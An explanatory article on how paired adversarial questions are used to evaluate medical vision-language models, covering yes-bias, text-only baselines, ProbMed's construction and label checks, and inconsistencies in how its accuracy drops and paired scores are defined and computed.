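# Paired adversarial questions in the evaluation of medical vision-language models

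## How can a model score well on medical image questions without reading the image?

Paired adversarial questions test AI models that answer questions about medical images. The tester asks two questions about each image, one about something it shows (the right answer is "yes") and one about something it does not show (the right answer is "no"). The model earns credit only if it gets both right. Researchers turned to these pairs because the usual score counts each right answer separately, and on some question sets a program that never receives the image gets more than nine in ten answers right. A high score on those sets is poor evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

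### From an X-ray to an answer

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in text. It typically has two main parts. An image encoder converts the picture into a long list of numbers that represent its contents. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, produces an answer from those numbers and the words of the question. MedGemma, the open medical model described in Google Research and Google DeepMind's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), works this way. Its smaller version resizes each image to 896 by 896 pixels and passes it through an encoder with 400 million parameters (numbers adjusted during training). The encoder's output then goes to the language model.

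Suppose a user uploads a chest X-ray and types "Is the heart enlarged?" The language model receives the encoded image and the question, then computes the most likely next word, which for a question like this is nearly always "yes" or "no". The text-writing part of such systems draws on the image features at every word, which lets the image influence the answer but doesn't guarantee that it will. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, a 2026 review, overstates the effect of this design when it describes it as "ensuring the output text is grounded in the image content". Whether the image influences the answer depends on what the model learned in training. The model has also learned from a great deal of text which findings are common and how people ask about them, and that can be enough to determine the answer without the image.

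### VQA-RAD and raw accuracy

Developers compare such models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers. In medical visual question answering, each question is about an accompanying image. A widely used example is VQA-RAD, which Lau, Gayen and colleagues (2018) describe in *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images*. They took 315 images from a public archive of teaching cases, one per patient: 107 chest X-rays, 104 head scans and 104 abdominal CT scans. Fifteen clinical trainees wrote questions they might ask a colleague and supplied the answers. Including rewordings, the set has 3,515 questions.

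Some of these questions are open-ended ("The image is taken in what plane?"). More than half of the freely written questions have only a few possible answers, and 92% of those are yes/no questions. Benchmark builders like yes/no questions because a computer can mark them. Marking open answers takes judgment. Lau and colleagues, for example, gave half a point for "right lung" where the reference answer was "right upper lobe".

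Raw accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. It remains a standard measure. For example, the MedGemma report gives accuracy on the yes/no part of VQA-RAD alongside a score for word overlap.

Lau and colleagues recognized that accuracy needs a baseline for comparison. On the closed-ended questions in their test set, always answering "yes" scored 42.8% and always answering "no" scored 48.9%. (The two do not add up to 100% because a few questions have answers such as "left".) The best model at the time reached 60.6%, 11.7 percentage points above always answering "no". A model trained only on everyday photographs got 44.4%, which was below that baseline.

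In their breakdown by question type, always answering "yes" scored 57.7% on questions about size, such as whether the heart is enlarged, and always answering "no" scored 34.6%. On questions about whether something is abnormal, "yes" scored 33.3% and "no" scored 58.3%. A program that answered "yes" to size questions and "no" to abnormality questions would therefore beat both of these fixed strategies without seeing an image. It would need only the wording of the question and some idea of which answer is usually correct for each type.

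### What a constant answer earns

Among the freely written questions in VQA-RAD, 405 have the answer "yes" and 406 have "no", so a model gains little on the whole set by always giving the same answer. That strategy can score well when one answer is correct more often than the other.

A program that answers "yes" to every yes/no question, without reading the image, gets a score equal to the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes". It scores 100% if the correct answer is always "yes" and 50% if the answers are evenly split. On *HalluCXR*, a chest X-ray benchmark for which Wang and Li (2026) used a split of 79% "yes" and 21% "no", it would score 79%.

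Two measures from medical testing separate what raw accuracy runs together. Sensitivity is the share of present findings that a model confirms. Specificity is the share of absent findings that it denies. The program that always prints "yes" has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. If *p* is the share of questions whose right answer is "yes", then

accuracy = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × specificity.

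Specificity has little effect on the score when *p* is close to 1. It has no effect when *p* equals 1, so false alarms on other images could not lower the score, however many there were.

The distortion can reverse a ranking. The table below adds two more imaginary programs. The first can answer 60% of the questions of each kind from the image and says "yes" to the rest. The second favors neither answer and is right 90% of the time, whether the finding is present or absent.

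| | Always "yes" | Settles 60%, says "yes" to the rest | Right 90% of the time on either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Specificity | 0% | 60% | 90% |
| Accuracy, all answers "yes" | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Accuracy, 79 "yes" and 21 "no" | 79% | 91.6% | 90% |
| Accuracy, even split | 50% | 80% | 90% |

Most people would want the third program to read their scans. Yet it scores lowest when every answer is "yes", and it still scores below the second program when 79% of the answers are "yes" and 21% are "no".

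An answer habit is a tendency to give the same answer, "yes" or "no", whatever the image shows. The first program in the table relies only on such a habit. The second has a habit and some real ability, but nobody could tell the two apart on a set where every answer is "yes". If the habit is to answer "no", a key full of absent findings inflates the score in the same way. The tendency to answer "yes" is well known in vision-language models generally and is called the yes-bias. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) notes that it occurs across a wide variety of two-answer tasks.

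In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight open systems 2,548 yes/no questions about chest X-rays. One of them, the medical model LLaVA-Med-7B, said "yes" to every question it answered. This gave it 59.7% accuracy on the 1,852 questions that asked whether a finding was present, which a reader could easily mistake for modest skill.

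Lotfinia and colleagues also tested a text-only version of MedGemma, which received the question but no X-ray. For 452 of the questions, a radiologist had marked the finding in the image, so every finding was present. The text-only model scored 91.8% on these questions, 4.5 percentage points more than Gemma-4-26B, a general-purpose model that did receive the X-rays. On another 1,400 questions, 650 with the answer "yes" and 750 with "no", the text-only model scored only 46.4%.

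The text-only model's habit of answering "yes" explains nearly all of that fall. It said "yes" to 92.6% of the questions about whether a finding was present. A rule that ignored the image and the question and said "yes" at random 92.6% of the time would score, on average, 92.6% on the first set and about 47% on the second. The model's actual scores were within a point of these.

One remedy is to report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. A model that answers "yes" at a fixed rate regardless of its input has a balanced accuracy of 50%, whatever the rate and whatever the answer key, because any gain in sensitivity is matched by an equal loss in specificity. LLaVA-Med-7B had an accuracy of 59.7% but a balanced accuracy of 50.0%, and the text-only model had a balanced accuracy of 49.4%. A model can still score above 50% without using the image if the benchmark asks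 about one disease mostly when it is present and another mostly when it is absent, because the disease names are then clues to the answers.

Accuracy on VQA-RAD and similar benchmarks overstates visual reasoning, according to *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026), and a model's confidence does not reveal the problem either. *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026) found that models answering yes/no questions had an average confidence of around 0.79 when given a black rectangle or no image, and of 0.90 when given an image from an unrelated case.

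### The same habit in true-false exams

Test psychologists studied this problem long before vision-language models existed. Students who do not know the answer to a true-false item tend to mark it "true". Psychologists call this acquiescence, and Knight (1972), in *Manipulating Response Set in the True-False Test*, traces studies of it back to 1927. The best-known work is a series of papers from the 1940s by the American psychologist Lee Cronbach.

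Knight retells Cronbach's example of two students who guess every answer on a ten-item true-false exam. One marks five items "true" and five "false", and the other marks seven "true" and three "false". If the exam has five true and five false statements, both can expect five points on average. If it has seven true statements and three false ones, the first student can still expect five, but the second can expect 5.8 and cannot score below four. The second student knows no more than the first, but can expect a higher score because they mark "true" more often and most of the statements are true.

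Cronbach also found that false statements made better test items. Samuel Messick explains why in the encyclopedia entry *Response Sets*. Acquiescence narrows the gap between strong and weak students on true statements, because weak students get those right anyway, and widens it on false statements. The imaginary programs show the same pattern. The one that always says "yes" and the one that can settle 60% of the questions both score 100% on present findings, but they score 0% and 60% respectively on absent findings.

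The parallel applies to scores but not to causes. Messick links acquiescence in people partly to temperament, while researchers who have looked for a cause in vision-language models have tentatively pointed to lopsided training data. Students acquiesce mainly when they are unsure, so a student who marks too many items "true" may still know a fair amount. Likewise, a model that says "yes" too often may still get some information from the image.

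### One X-ray, two questions

If a benchmark asks only about findings that the image shows, a model can get every question right by always answering "yes". Such a benchmark is easy to make by accident. *Worse than Random?* (Yan, He and colleagues, 2024) uses 272 closed-ended test questions from VQA-RAD, of which 118 have the answer "yes". A model that always answers "yes" would score 43% on the full set and 100% on those 118.

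Yan and colleagues wrote an adversarial partner for each of the 118 questions and built a much larger benchmark, ProbMed, from such pairs. The published version of their paper, Yan, He and colleagues (2025), illustrates the idea with one chest X-ray. The X-ray's caption describes thickening of the pleura, the thin membrane around the lungs, on both sides of the chest "in the upper and middle lung fields".

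The original question is whether there is pleural thickening on both sides in the upper and middle lung fields. The model correctly answers "yes", and an ordinary benchmark would count this as one correct answer out of one. The adversarial question keeps the image and the finding but changes the location to the lower lung fields. The model answers "yes" again, which is now wrong, so the pair scores zero under ProbMed's rule.

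Taken alone, the first "yes" could have come from a model that found the thickening and located it correctly. The second "yes" makes that doubtful, because it was about a part of the lungs where the caption reports no thickening. The model may say "yes" to any question of this form, or it may have detected the thickening without being able to tell where it is, which would be a real but limited use of the image. A question about a finding that is absent from the whole X-ray would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

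## How is a question paired with its adversarial counterpart?

ProbMed has two kinds of adversarial question about disease. One puts a real finding in the wrong place, as in the pleural thickening example. The other names a finding that is not in the benchmark's record for that image. A program generates both kinds from these records, so an omission in a record can cause an error in the answer key.

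### From captions and boxes to records

Yan and colleagues took 4,543 of their images from MedICaT, a collection of 217,000 captioned figures from open-access biomedical papers. They chose figures that showed a single organ in a single type of scan, with a clear indication of whether the organ was normal. The other 1,760 images, split between healthy and abnormal cases, came from ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,000 frontal chest X-rays. ChestX-ray14 includes 880 X-rays with abnormalities marked by rectangles called bounding boxes. Together, the 6,303 images cover X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans of the abdomen, brain, chest and spine.

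The record for each image lists the type of scan, the organ, any conditions and each condition's position, if known. For the MedICaT images, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 compiled the list of conditions from the caption. Its instructions were to add nothing to the caption, to leave out anything the image could not show, such as the patient's history, and to record a location only if the caption stated one. In one worked example from the prompt, the caption mentions a cervical mass on an MRI but not its location, so the correct output gives the location as "None".

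For the ChestX-ray14 images, a program turned the bounding boxes into words. Yan and colleagues show an X-ray with three labels: atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), infiltration and pneumonia. Only the pneumonia has a box, which the program describes as "lower left". On the 1,024 by 1,024 pixel scale of ChestX-ray14 images, the box lies at the viewer's lower right, so "left" seems to mean the patient's left, as is usual in radiology. A model that found the pneumonia but took "left" to mean the picture's left would get the question wrong.

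### One brain scan, nine questions

The same illustration uses a brain CT scan whose caption reports "an expansive lesion" in the right temporal lobe, at the side of the brain. The scan's record contains one condition with one position. The program writes nine questions from this record, shortened slightly in the table.

| Question type | Original question (answer "yes") | Adversarial question (answer "no") |
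|---|---|---|
| Modality (type of scan) | Is this a CT scan? | Is this an MRI? |
| Organ | Does this show a brain? | Does this show an abdomen? |
| Abnormality | Does this CT scan show any abnormality of the brain? | None |
| Condition/finding | Is an expansive lesion present? | Is leptomeningeal and gyral calcification present? |
| Position | Is an expansive lesion present in the right temporal lobe? | Is an expansive lesion present in the right thalamus? |

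Each original question asks about one item in the record. To make the adversarial counterpart, the program replaces that item with a randomly chosen alternative. For example, it replaces a CT scan with an MRI or an X-ray, and the brain with one of three other body parts. In the position question, it changes the lesion's location to the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain.

Conditions and positions have far more alternatives. For each combination of organ and scan type, Yan and colleagues compiled the distinct condition names and positions from the records. The 270 brain CT scans yielded 335 condition names and 209 positions. The calcification in the example, which affects the brain's folds and the membranes over them, presumably comes from the record of another brain CT scan. Choosing from such a list makes the crudest mismatches, such as asking whether a chest X-ray shows a brain tumor,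 unlikely.

The full wording of the condition and position questions also includes the fact that the image is a brain CT scan, so a model can attempt them without recognizing the organ or the type of scan.

### Questions without a partner

ProbMed has 57,132 questions, about nine per image, and 28,003 of them have the answer "yes". Not every question belongs to a pair. Abnormality questions have no partner on the same image, and those with the answer "no" come from images of normal organs. A normal image has no recorded finding from which to build an original condition question, so it gets a single condition question, with the answer "no", and no position question. An abnormal image gets one pair for each recorded condition and one for each recorded position, so the X-ray with three labels and one box has three condition pairs and one position pair.

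An appendix to the paper lists one abnormality question for every image, which does not fit the published totals. The brain CT results cover 270 images but only 34 abnormality questions. The totals do fit if Yan and colleagues asked the abnormality question about equal numbers of normal and abnormal images and skipped the rest. Each pair has one "yes" and one "no" answer, and the abnormality questions would also be evenly split, so any surplus of "no" answers would have to come from the one unpaired condition question asked about each normal image. The surplus for brain CT scans is 17, half the number of abnormality questions. For the whole benchmark it is 1,126, which implies 1,126 normal images and 2,252 abnormality questions.

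By the same arithmetic, ProbMed has 26,877 complete pairs. Of these, 12,606 ask about the type of scan or the organ, and the other 14,271 ask about conditions and positions. An overall ProbMed score therefore only partly measures diagnostic skill.

The single condition questions also have the problem that pairing was meant to solve. The answer to all 1,126 is "no", so a model that habitually says "no" scores well on them.

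### The hand-made VQA-RAD pairs

VQA-RAD provides questions and answers but not the records a program would need to generate adversarial counterparts automatically, so medical experts wrote the 118 adversarial questions by hand. Working only from the original question and its answer, they had to write a new question whose answer was certain to be "no". The safest way to do that is to reverse the meaning of the original.

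In a longer preprint, Yan and colleagues call the adversarial questions for VQA-RAD "less challenging" than ProbMed's because many are simple negations. The published version omits this remark and mentions only the limited information and small scale, so its readers could easily assume that the VQA-RAD and ProbMed results come from the same kind of test.

On their project page, Yan and colleagues confusingly describe the partner of a question about one finding as a "negated question" about a different, absent finding. Substitution is a better name for what the program does, because the ProbMed questions in the brain CT example contain no negation. For instance, "Is this an MRI?" is a positive question whose answer is "no".

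### Why negation and substitution test different skills

Suppose a chest X-ray shows a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). The original question is "Is there a pleural effusion?" A negated partner would be "Is the chest free of pleural effusion?" A substituted partner would be "Is there a pneumothorax?", which asks about air around the lung.

Both questions in the negated pair depend on the same fact about the image. Once a model has detected fluid, it only has to interpret "free of" correctly to answer the second question. If it answers "yes" to both, the answers contradict each other, so one must be wrong whatever the X-ray shows. The model may have detected the fluid correctly and misinterpreted only the wording of the second question.

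An X-ray can show both an effusion and a pneumothorax, so answering "yes" to both questions in the substituted pair is a mistake only if the X-ray has no pneumothorax. To answer "no" to the pneumothorax question for the right reason, the model has to know what a pneumothorax looks like and find no sign of one. A model could fail because it says "yes" to everything, or because it recognizes effusions well but pneumothoraces poorly.

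Negated and substituted pairs both catch a model that always answers "yes", but a program could pass some negated pairs without the image. The VQA-RAD originals all have the answer "yes", so where an original is worded positively and its partner simply negates it, the program could answer "yes" to the positive wording and "no" to the negative wording. That rule would fail on ProbMed's substituted pairs because both questions are worded positively, so the program would answer "yes" to both.

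Some negated questions are also ambiguous. In reply to "Is there no effusion?", the answer "no" can mean either that there is no effusion or that there is one. A program that grades only the word "no" cannot distinguish the two meanings. Wording such as "free of" avoids this ambiguity.

Position questions are a special case of substitution in which the finding stays the same and only its location changes. As with the pleural thickening, a model may wrongly answer "yes" because it detected the finding but could not locate it, so interpreting a failed pair requires knowing which part of the question changed.

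### When "no" is the wrong label

Substitution needs more information about the image than negation does. If an X-ray shows an effusion, the chest is not free of effusion, but it may still have a pneumothorax, so somebody has to establish separately that it does not.

For conditions in MedICaT images, ProbMed has stronger evidence for its "yes" answers than for its "no" answers. A "yes" is based on a statement in the caption, while the corresponding "no" is based on the caption not mentioning the condition asked about. A figure caption in a journal article usually points out what the article is about, and its author has no reason to list everything else in the image. For example, the caption of the brain CT scan describes one lesion and doesn't mention calcification, which could still be present.

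If the scan did contain such a calcification, the "no" in the answer key would be wrong. A model that detected both the lesion and the calcification would answer "yes" twice and fail the pair, while a model that detected only the lesion would pass. Because both answers must match the key, a model that made no errors could pass at most 95% of the pairs in a category if 5% of the adversarial labels were false.

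Synonyms are another possible source of error. The 270 brain CT scans have 335 distinct condition names, which suggests that the names are largely free phrases from captions and not terms from a fixed list. One radiologist may write "expansive lesion" where another would write "mass". If the program chose "mass" as the alternative to "expansive lesion", the question would have the label "no" although the image showed what it asked about. Overlapping positions could cause the same error, for instance if "right hemisphere" replaced "right temporal lobe", which lies within it. Yan and colleagues say only that the choice is random and describe no step for removing synonyms or overlapping positions.

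Modality and organ questions carry much less risk of label errors, because a brain CT scan is plainly not an MRI. Images that showed more than one organ or type of scan could have caused errors, but Yan and colleagues excluded them when they selected the MedICaT figures. Most label errors are therefore likely to be in the condition and position questions.

### When the wording gives the answer away

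A correctly labeled adversarial question can still be a poor test if the randomly chosen finding or position is so implausible that a model can reject it from general knowledge. For example, if a record lists an enlarged heart and the program chooses the top of the right lung as the false position, a language model trained on enough medical text could answer "no" without the X-ray.

How often a name appears can also be a clue to the answer. The original questions about abnormal ChestX-ray14 images come from 14 standard disease labels, such as pneumonia and atelectasis, while the full list of condition names for chest X-rays has 1,418 entries. If the program gave every name on that list the same chance, the 14 labels would appear in only about 1% of the adversarial condition questions for chest X-rays. A model could then pass nearly all the condition pairs on these images without using the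 images, by answering "yes" to the 14 labels and "no" to everything else. Yan and colleagues do not say how the program weights the names, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Benchmark builders could reduce the problem by choosing each false finding about as often as it occurs as a true one, so that its name alone would give little clue to the answer. They could also choose findings that resemble the true one or often occur with it. This would make the questions harder to answer from the text, but it would raise the risk of false labels, because a finding that often accompanies the recorded one is more likely to be present but unmentioned. Someone would then have to check the images.

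### What the label checks covered

Yan and colleagues had two people check the benchmark's records for 100 randomly chosen images and the 1,090 questions that came from those records. The published paper calls the reviewers medical experts, and the longer preprint identifies them as a medical postdoc and a medical graduate student. On average, they judged 94% of the records and 97.79% of the questions to be correct.

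The second figure is higher partly because an error in an image's record need not affect every question about that image. If GPT-4 misread the location of a lesion, the questions about the type of scan and the organ would still be right. Each image has four questions about scan type and organ, so these make up about 400 of the 1,090. At the overall rate, about 24 questions have errors. If all 24 were among the roughly 345 adversarial questions about conditions or positions, about 7% of those would be wrong. That is an upper estimate, and Yan and colleagues don't break down the errors by question type, which could narrow it.

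They also do not say whether the reviewers compared the labels with the images or with the captions. The difference matters most for the "no" labels. A reviewer who read only the brain CT scan's caption would approve the calcification question, because the caption does not mention calcification. Only someone who examined the scan could discover the calcification. The check is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 usually extracted the information in the captions correctly, but weaker evidence that the findings in the adversarial questions are absent from the images.

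Yan and colleagues then used the same sample to test whether label errors affected the results. They scored OpenAI's GPT-4o, counting a pair as correct only if both answers were right. It got 55.63% on all the checked questions, 55.59% on those the reviewers had judged valid, and 55.60% on the full benchmark. Yan and colleagues conclude that their evaluation is "highly robust" to the errors.

Removing the 24 invalid questions could hardly have changed the score much. Even if each had spoiled a different pair, the score would have risen by less than three percentage points. The result shows that the errors the reviewers found made little difference to GPT-4o's overall score. It does not show the effect of errors they missed, because those questions remain in the valid set. It also does not give separate results for condition and position questions, where errors are most likely, or for models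 whose answer habits differ from GPT-4o's.

The published figures are also inconsistent. Yan and colleagues repeated the comparison on smaller random samples of the 100 images. In the sample of 80 images, 95.73% of the 821 questions were valid, which leaves about 35 invalid ones. But the full set of 100 images, which includes those 80, has only about 24. Either the errors were counted differently in the two cases, or one of the figures is wrong. If 35 is right, at least 3.2% of the checked questions were invalid, not 2.2%. Most of the questions would still be valid, but the exact error rate is less certain than two decimal places suggest.

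None of these checks addresses implausible questions. The reviewers could correctly approve a "no" label for an enlarged heart at the top of the right lung, and GPT-4o's score would not show whether it had used the image to answer. A direct test would be to give a model the ProbMed questions with no image, or with a blank one, and count how many pairs it passes. Neither version of the paper reports such a test, and the leaderboard in *ProbMed* (Yan, He and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark's code repository, has a row for random choice but none for a text-only model. Researchers have run comparable tests on other medical questions. In *PSF-Med* (2026), the text-only answers of one version of MedGemma agreed with its usual answers 84–89% of the time.

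## What does "accuracy without the adversarial pair" mean?

Yan and colleagues changed the meaning of this phrase between the first preprint and the published paper. In the 2024 preprint, accuracy without adversarial pairs is the share of original questions a model gets right. In the 2025 paper, the corresponding figure is the share of all questions the model gets right, including the adversarial ones. In both versions, they subtract paired accuracy from this figure and report the difference as a drop. The same answers from the same model can therefore give a drop of 71 points in the preprint and 37 in the published paper.

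### Three scores from one set of answers

For a set of complete pairs, the three scores are:

original-only accuracy = original questions right ÷ number of pairs

averaged accuracy = (original questions right + adversarial questions right) ÷ (2 × number of pairs)

paired accuracy = pairs with both questions right ÷ number of pairs

Suppose a model answers four pairs like this:

| Pair | Original question (key: "yes") | Adversarial question (key: "no") | Pair right? |
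|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | Yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | No |
| 3 | yes | yes | No |
| 4 | no | no | No |

The model gets three of the four original questions right, so its original-only accuracy is 75%. It gets five of all eight questions right, so its averaged accuracy is 62.5%. It gets both questions right in one of the four pairs, so its paired accuracy is 25%. Paired accuracy is 50 points lower than original-only accuracy and 37.5 points lower than averaged accuracy.

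A program that always answers "yes" has an original-only accuracy of 100%, an averaged accuracy of 50% and a paired accuracy of 0%. One that always answers "no" scores 0%, 50% and 0%. Neither program looks at the image, but their original-only accuracies differ by 100 points.

On complete pairs, original-only accuracy is simply sensitivity, and averaged accuracy is balanced accuracy, so both are legitimate things to report.

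### The same models in both versions

The preprint's VQA-RAD comparison gives accuracy "before and after introducing adversarial pairs". The "before" score covers only the 118 original questions. LLaVA-v1, an open general-purpose model, got 114 of them right (96.61%). It got both questions right in 30 of the 118 pairs (25.42%).

The published paper reports the same 25.42%, but adds an averaged accuracy of 62.28%. That is 147 of the 236 questions, so LLaVA-v1 must have got 33 adversarial questions right. These counts imply that it got both answers right in 30 pairs, only the original right in 84, only the adversarial right in 3, and neither right in 1.

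The next table shows the same comparison for all seven models in the preprint. GPT-4V and Gemini Pro are commercial models from OpenAI and Google. CheXagent was trained on chest X-rays, and MiniGPT-v2 is another open general-purpose model.

| Model, on VQA-RAD | Original-only, 2024 (%) | Averaged, 2025 (%) | Paired, both versions (%) | Drop, 2024 (points) | Drop, 2025 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
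| LLaVA-v1 | 96.61 | 62.28 | 25.42 | 71.19 | 36.84 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 77.11 | 44.06 | 8.47 | 68.64 | 35.59 |
| LLaVA-Med | 81.35 | 43.22 | 3.38 | 77.97 | 39.83 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 72.03 | 66.10 | 46.61 | 25.42 | 19.49 |
| CheXagent | 53.38 | 55.50 | 21.18 | 32.20 | 34.32 |
| GPT-4V | 40.67 | 58.47 | 33.89 | 6.78 | 24.57 |
| Gemini Pro | 61.86 | 63.13 | 44.91 | 16.95 | 18.22 |

The mean drop on VQA-RAD was 42.7 points across seven models in the preprint and is 29.97 points across twelve in the published paper. The five added models account for little of the difference, because the published drops for the original seven average 29.8 points. The paired scores for those seven are the same in both versions, so the difference comes from the change in how accuracy without the adversarial pair is defined.

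On ProbMed, the mean drop fell from 44.7 points for seven models to 27.78 for twelve. The seven models in both versions have an average drop of 28.9 points in the later one, so the change in definition is again the main reason for the decrease. This comparison is less exact because the paired totals also rose, by about 3 points on average. CheXagent's paired total rose from 22.18% to 30.61%, although its scores by question type changed by less than a quarter of a point. The question types must have had different weights in the two totals.

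The new definition shrank some drops but more than tripled GPT-4V's on VQA-RAD, from 6.78 to 24.57 points. GPT-4V got only 48 of the 118 original questions right but, by the same arithmetic as before, 90 of the adversarial ones, so including the adversarial questions raised its unpaired score. Its drop was the smallest of the seven models in the preprint but is the third smallest in the published paper, after those of MiniGPT-v2 and Gemini Pro.

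BiomedGPT, a medical model that Yan and colleagues added in the second version of the preprint, shows the effect more clearly. On questions about the type of scan for brain CT images, its original-only accuracy was 25.18% and its paired accuracy was 24.44%, less than a point apart. Its averaged accuracy in the published paper is 62.03%, nearly 38 points above its paired accuracy. The average is higher because it includes the model's rejections of about 99% of the wrong scan types, which original-only accuracy does not count.

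The change also affects how to read the published text, where Yan and colleagues still write that the adversarial questions "lead to drastic accuracy drops". Both published scores come from the same questions and differ only in how the answers earn credit, so the drop does not come from adding harder questions. GPT-4o got 165 of the 236 VQA-RAD questions right (69.91%), and it got both questions right in 65 of the 118 pairs (55.08%).

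### The label on the published chart

The column headings in the published paper are clear, but the chart on its first page, which compares six models on condition and position questions, still has the label "w/o adversarial pair". A reader who knows the preprint would take the label to mean original-only accuracy.

The chart's scale shows that the bars labeled "w/o adversarial pair" are averaged accuracies, which include the adversarial questions. The labels on the vertical axis go up in steps of 20 and stop at 60. In the preprint, LLaVA-v1.6's original-only accuracy on position questions was 58% to 94%, depending on the type of image, or about 86% when weighted by the number of images. A bar that tall would not fit. Its averaged accuracy in the published appendix ranges from 34% to 49%, or about 46% overall, which would fit.

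### When one image has several pairs

Paired accuracy is also ambiguous. Each VQA-RAD pair stands alone, but a ProbMed image can have several condition pairs and several position pairs. In the preprint, Yan and colleagues count a hit only if the model "correctly answered all questions within the category for an image" (the all-questions rule). In the published text, they instead describe averaging over an image's pairs (the per-pair rule).

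The chest X-ray with three labels has three condition pairs. If a model gets five of the six questions right, it passes two pairs and fails one. For this image, it scores 67% under the per-pair rule and zero under the all-questions rule, while its averaged accuracy is 83%.

The all-questions rule gets stricter as the number of findings in an image grows. If a model had a 70% chance of passing each pair, independently of the others, it would have a 70% chance of a hit on an image with one pair and a 34% chance on an image with three. Under the per-pair rule, its expected score would be 70% on both images.

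Switching to the per-pair rule could only have raised the scores, since an image that passes under the all-questions rule also gets full marks under the per-pair rule. Yet all ten models' overall paired scores are identical to two decimal places in the second version of the preprint and the published paper.

The detailed results support the same conclusion. For conditions on the 270 brain CT scans, the published paired scores of all eleven models in the breakdown correspond to whole numbers of images. For example, 11.85%, 14.44%, 17.77% and 37.03% correspond to 32, 39, 48 and 100 images. About 253 of the 270 scans are abnormal, and they have at least 335 condition pairs in total, so many must have more than one pair. Under the per-pair rule, a model that passed one of two pairs would earn half an image, so some of the eleven totals should include fractions. LLaVA-Med-v1.5 fits the pattern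 too, and it does not appear in the earlier versions, so the whole numbers are not just old results carried over.

The released scoring script, calculate_score.py, shows that for the preprint, Yan and colleagues gave an image credit for conditions only if the model correctly answered every condition question about it. They scored positions the same way. The script covers the ten models of the second preprint and doesn't calculate averaged accuracy, so it doesn't show how they produced the new figures in 2025. Still, the published ProbMed scores almost certainly follow the all-questions rule, regardless of what the text describes.

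For questions about conditions and positions, a ProbMed paired score is the share of images on which the model passes every pair. The share of pairs it passes could be considerably higher. The drop from averaged accuracy on ProbMed comes partly from this stricter grouping and partly from the pairing itself.

### What goes into the ProbMed totals

The published paper describes the overall score as weighted by the number of questions of each type, but in the script, Yan and colleagues mostly weight it by the number of images. Scan type, organ, condition and position each get a weight of 6,303, the total number of images, even though normal images have no position question. The abnormality questions get a weight of about 2,252. These weights reproduce the published paired totals of 19.30% for LLaVA-v1, 24.96% for LLaVA-v1.6 and 30.61% for CheXagent.

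The unpaired total leaves out the abnormality questions, which have no partner. The script calculates original-only accuracy this way, and the published averaged accuracies are consistent with the same approach. Weighted by images, CheXagent's averaged accuracies are 59.9% for scan type, 61.2% for organ, 61.3% for conditions and 52.3% for positions. The mean of these four is 58.7%, its published total.

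CheXagent's published drop of 28 points therefore compares accuracy without the adversarial pair on four question types with paired accuracy on five. The fifth type, abnormality questions, raises the paired total because CheXagent scored 73% on it. On the four shared types, its paired accuracy is about 26.8% and the drop is about 32 points.

The single condition questions about normal images cause another mismatch, because their correct answer is "no" but the script processes them as original questions. A program that always answers "yes" therefore can't reach 100% on ProbMed's version of original-only accuracy. About 974 of the 3,120 chest X-rays are normal, so on chest X-ray conditions the program would score 68.8% by original-only accuracy, 34.4% by averaged accuracy and 0% by paired accuracy. LLaVA-v1 scored 68.52%, 34.41% and 0.12%. Without that comparison, a reader might take LLaVA-v1's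 34.41% as a sign that it tends to answer "no".

On ProbMed as a whole, the same program would get about 95.5% original-only accuracy, 47.8% averaged accuracy and 4.1% paired accuracy. The 4.1% comes entirely from abnormality questions, half of which have "yes" as the correct answer.

How the script marks individual answers affects all of these scores. It accepts any reply containing "Yes" when the key is "yes", and any reply containing "No" when the key is "no". A reply that begins "Normal" therefore passes as a "no". A reply containing both words is always marked correct, and a refusal is always marked wrong. The script's results don't show how often such replies occur, but a model that often declines to answer can fall below 50% averaged accuracy without preferring "yes" or "no".

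The script for reproducing the overall drop on ProbMed has a bug. One line should print accuracy without adversarial pairs, accuracy with them, and the difference, but it prints the first figure three times.

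## What does the gap between the two measures reveal?

A drop from unpaired to paired accuracy means that in many pairs a model got one question right and the other wrong. A model will show this drop if it tends to answer "yes", tends to answer "no", or makes mistakes without favoring either answer. Counting how many pairs had each outcome can distinguish some of these cases, which the size of the drop can't do.

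### Four outcomes for a pair

Each of the two answers is right or wrong, so a pair can turn out in four ways.

| Share of pairs | Original question (key: "yes") | Adversarial question (key: "no") | The model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | right | right | "yes", then "no" |
| *b* | right | wrong | "yes" twice |
| *c* | wrong | right | "no" twice |
| *d* | wrong | wrong | "no", then "yes" |

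The four shares add up to 1. The last column assumes that the model never refuses, because a refusal also counts as wrong. The three scores from the previous section become:

original-only accuracy = *a* + *b*

averaged accuracy = *a* + (*b* + *c*) ÷ 2

paired accuracy = *a*

Subtracting paired accuracy from the other two gives the drops that Yan and colleagues reported in each version of their paper:

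2024 drop (original-only minus paired) = *b*

2025 drop (averaged minus paired) = (*b* + *c*) ÷ 2

The 2024 drop is therefore the share of pairs in which the model answered "yes" twice. It can't detect a tendency to answer "no", since a program that always answers "no" has a 2024 drop of zero. The 2025 drop for that program is 50 points, the same as for a program that always answers "yes". Neither drop includes *d*, the pairs in which both answers were wrong.

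Two other combinations are more informative. Sensitivity is *a* + *b* and specificity is *a* + *c*, so

sensitivity − specificity = *b* − *c*

This difference shows which way the model leans. It is positive if the model says "yes" too readily and negative if it says "no" too readily. The other combination is

*a* − *d* = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 2 × averaged accuracy − 1

Medical statisticians call this the Youden index. It is 1 for a model that answers every question correctly and 0 for one that always gives the same answer. It falls below 0 if the model gets both questions in a pair wrong more often than it gets both right.

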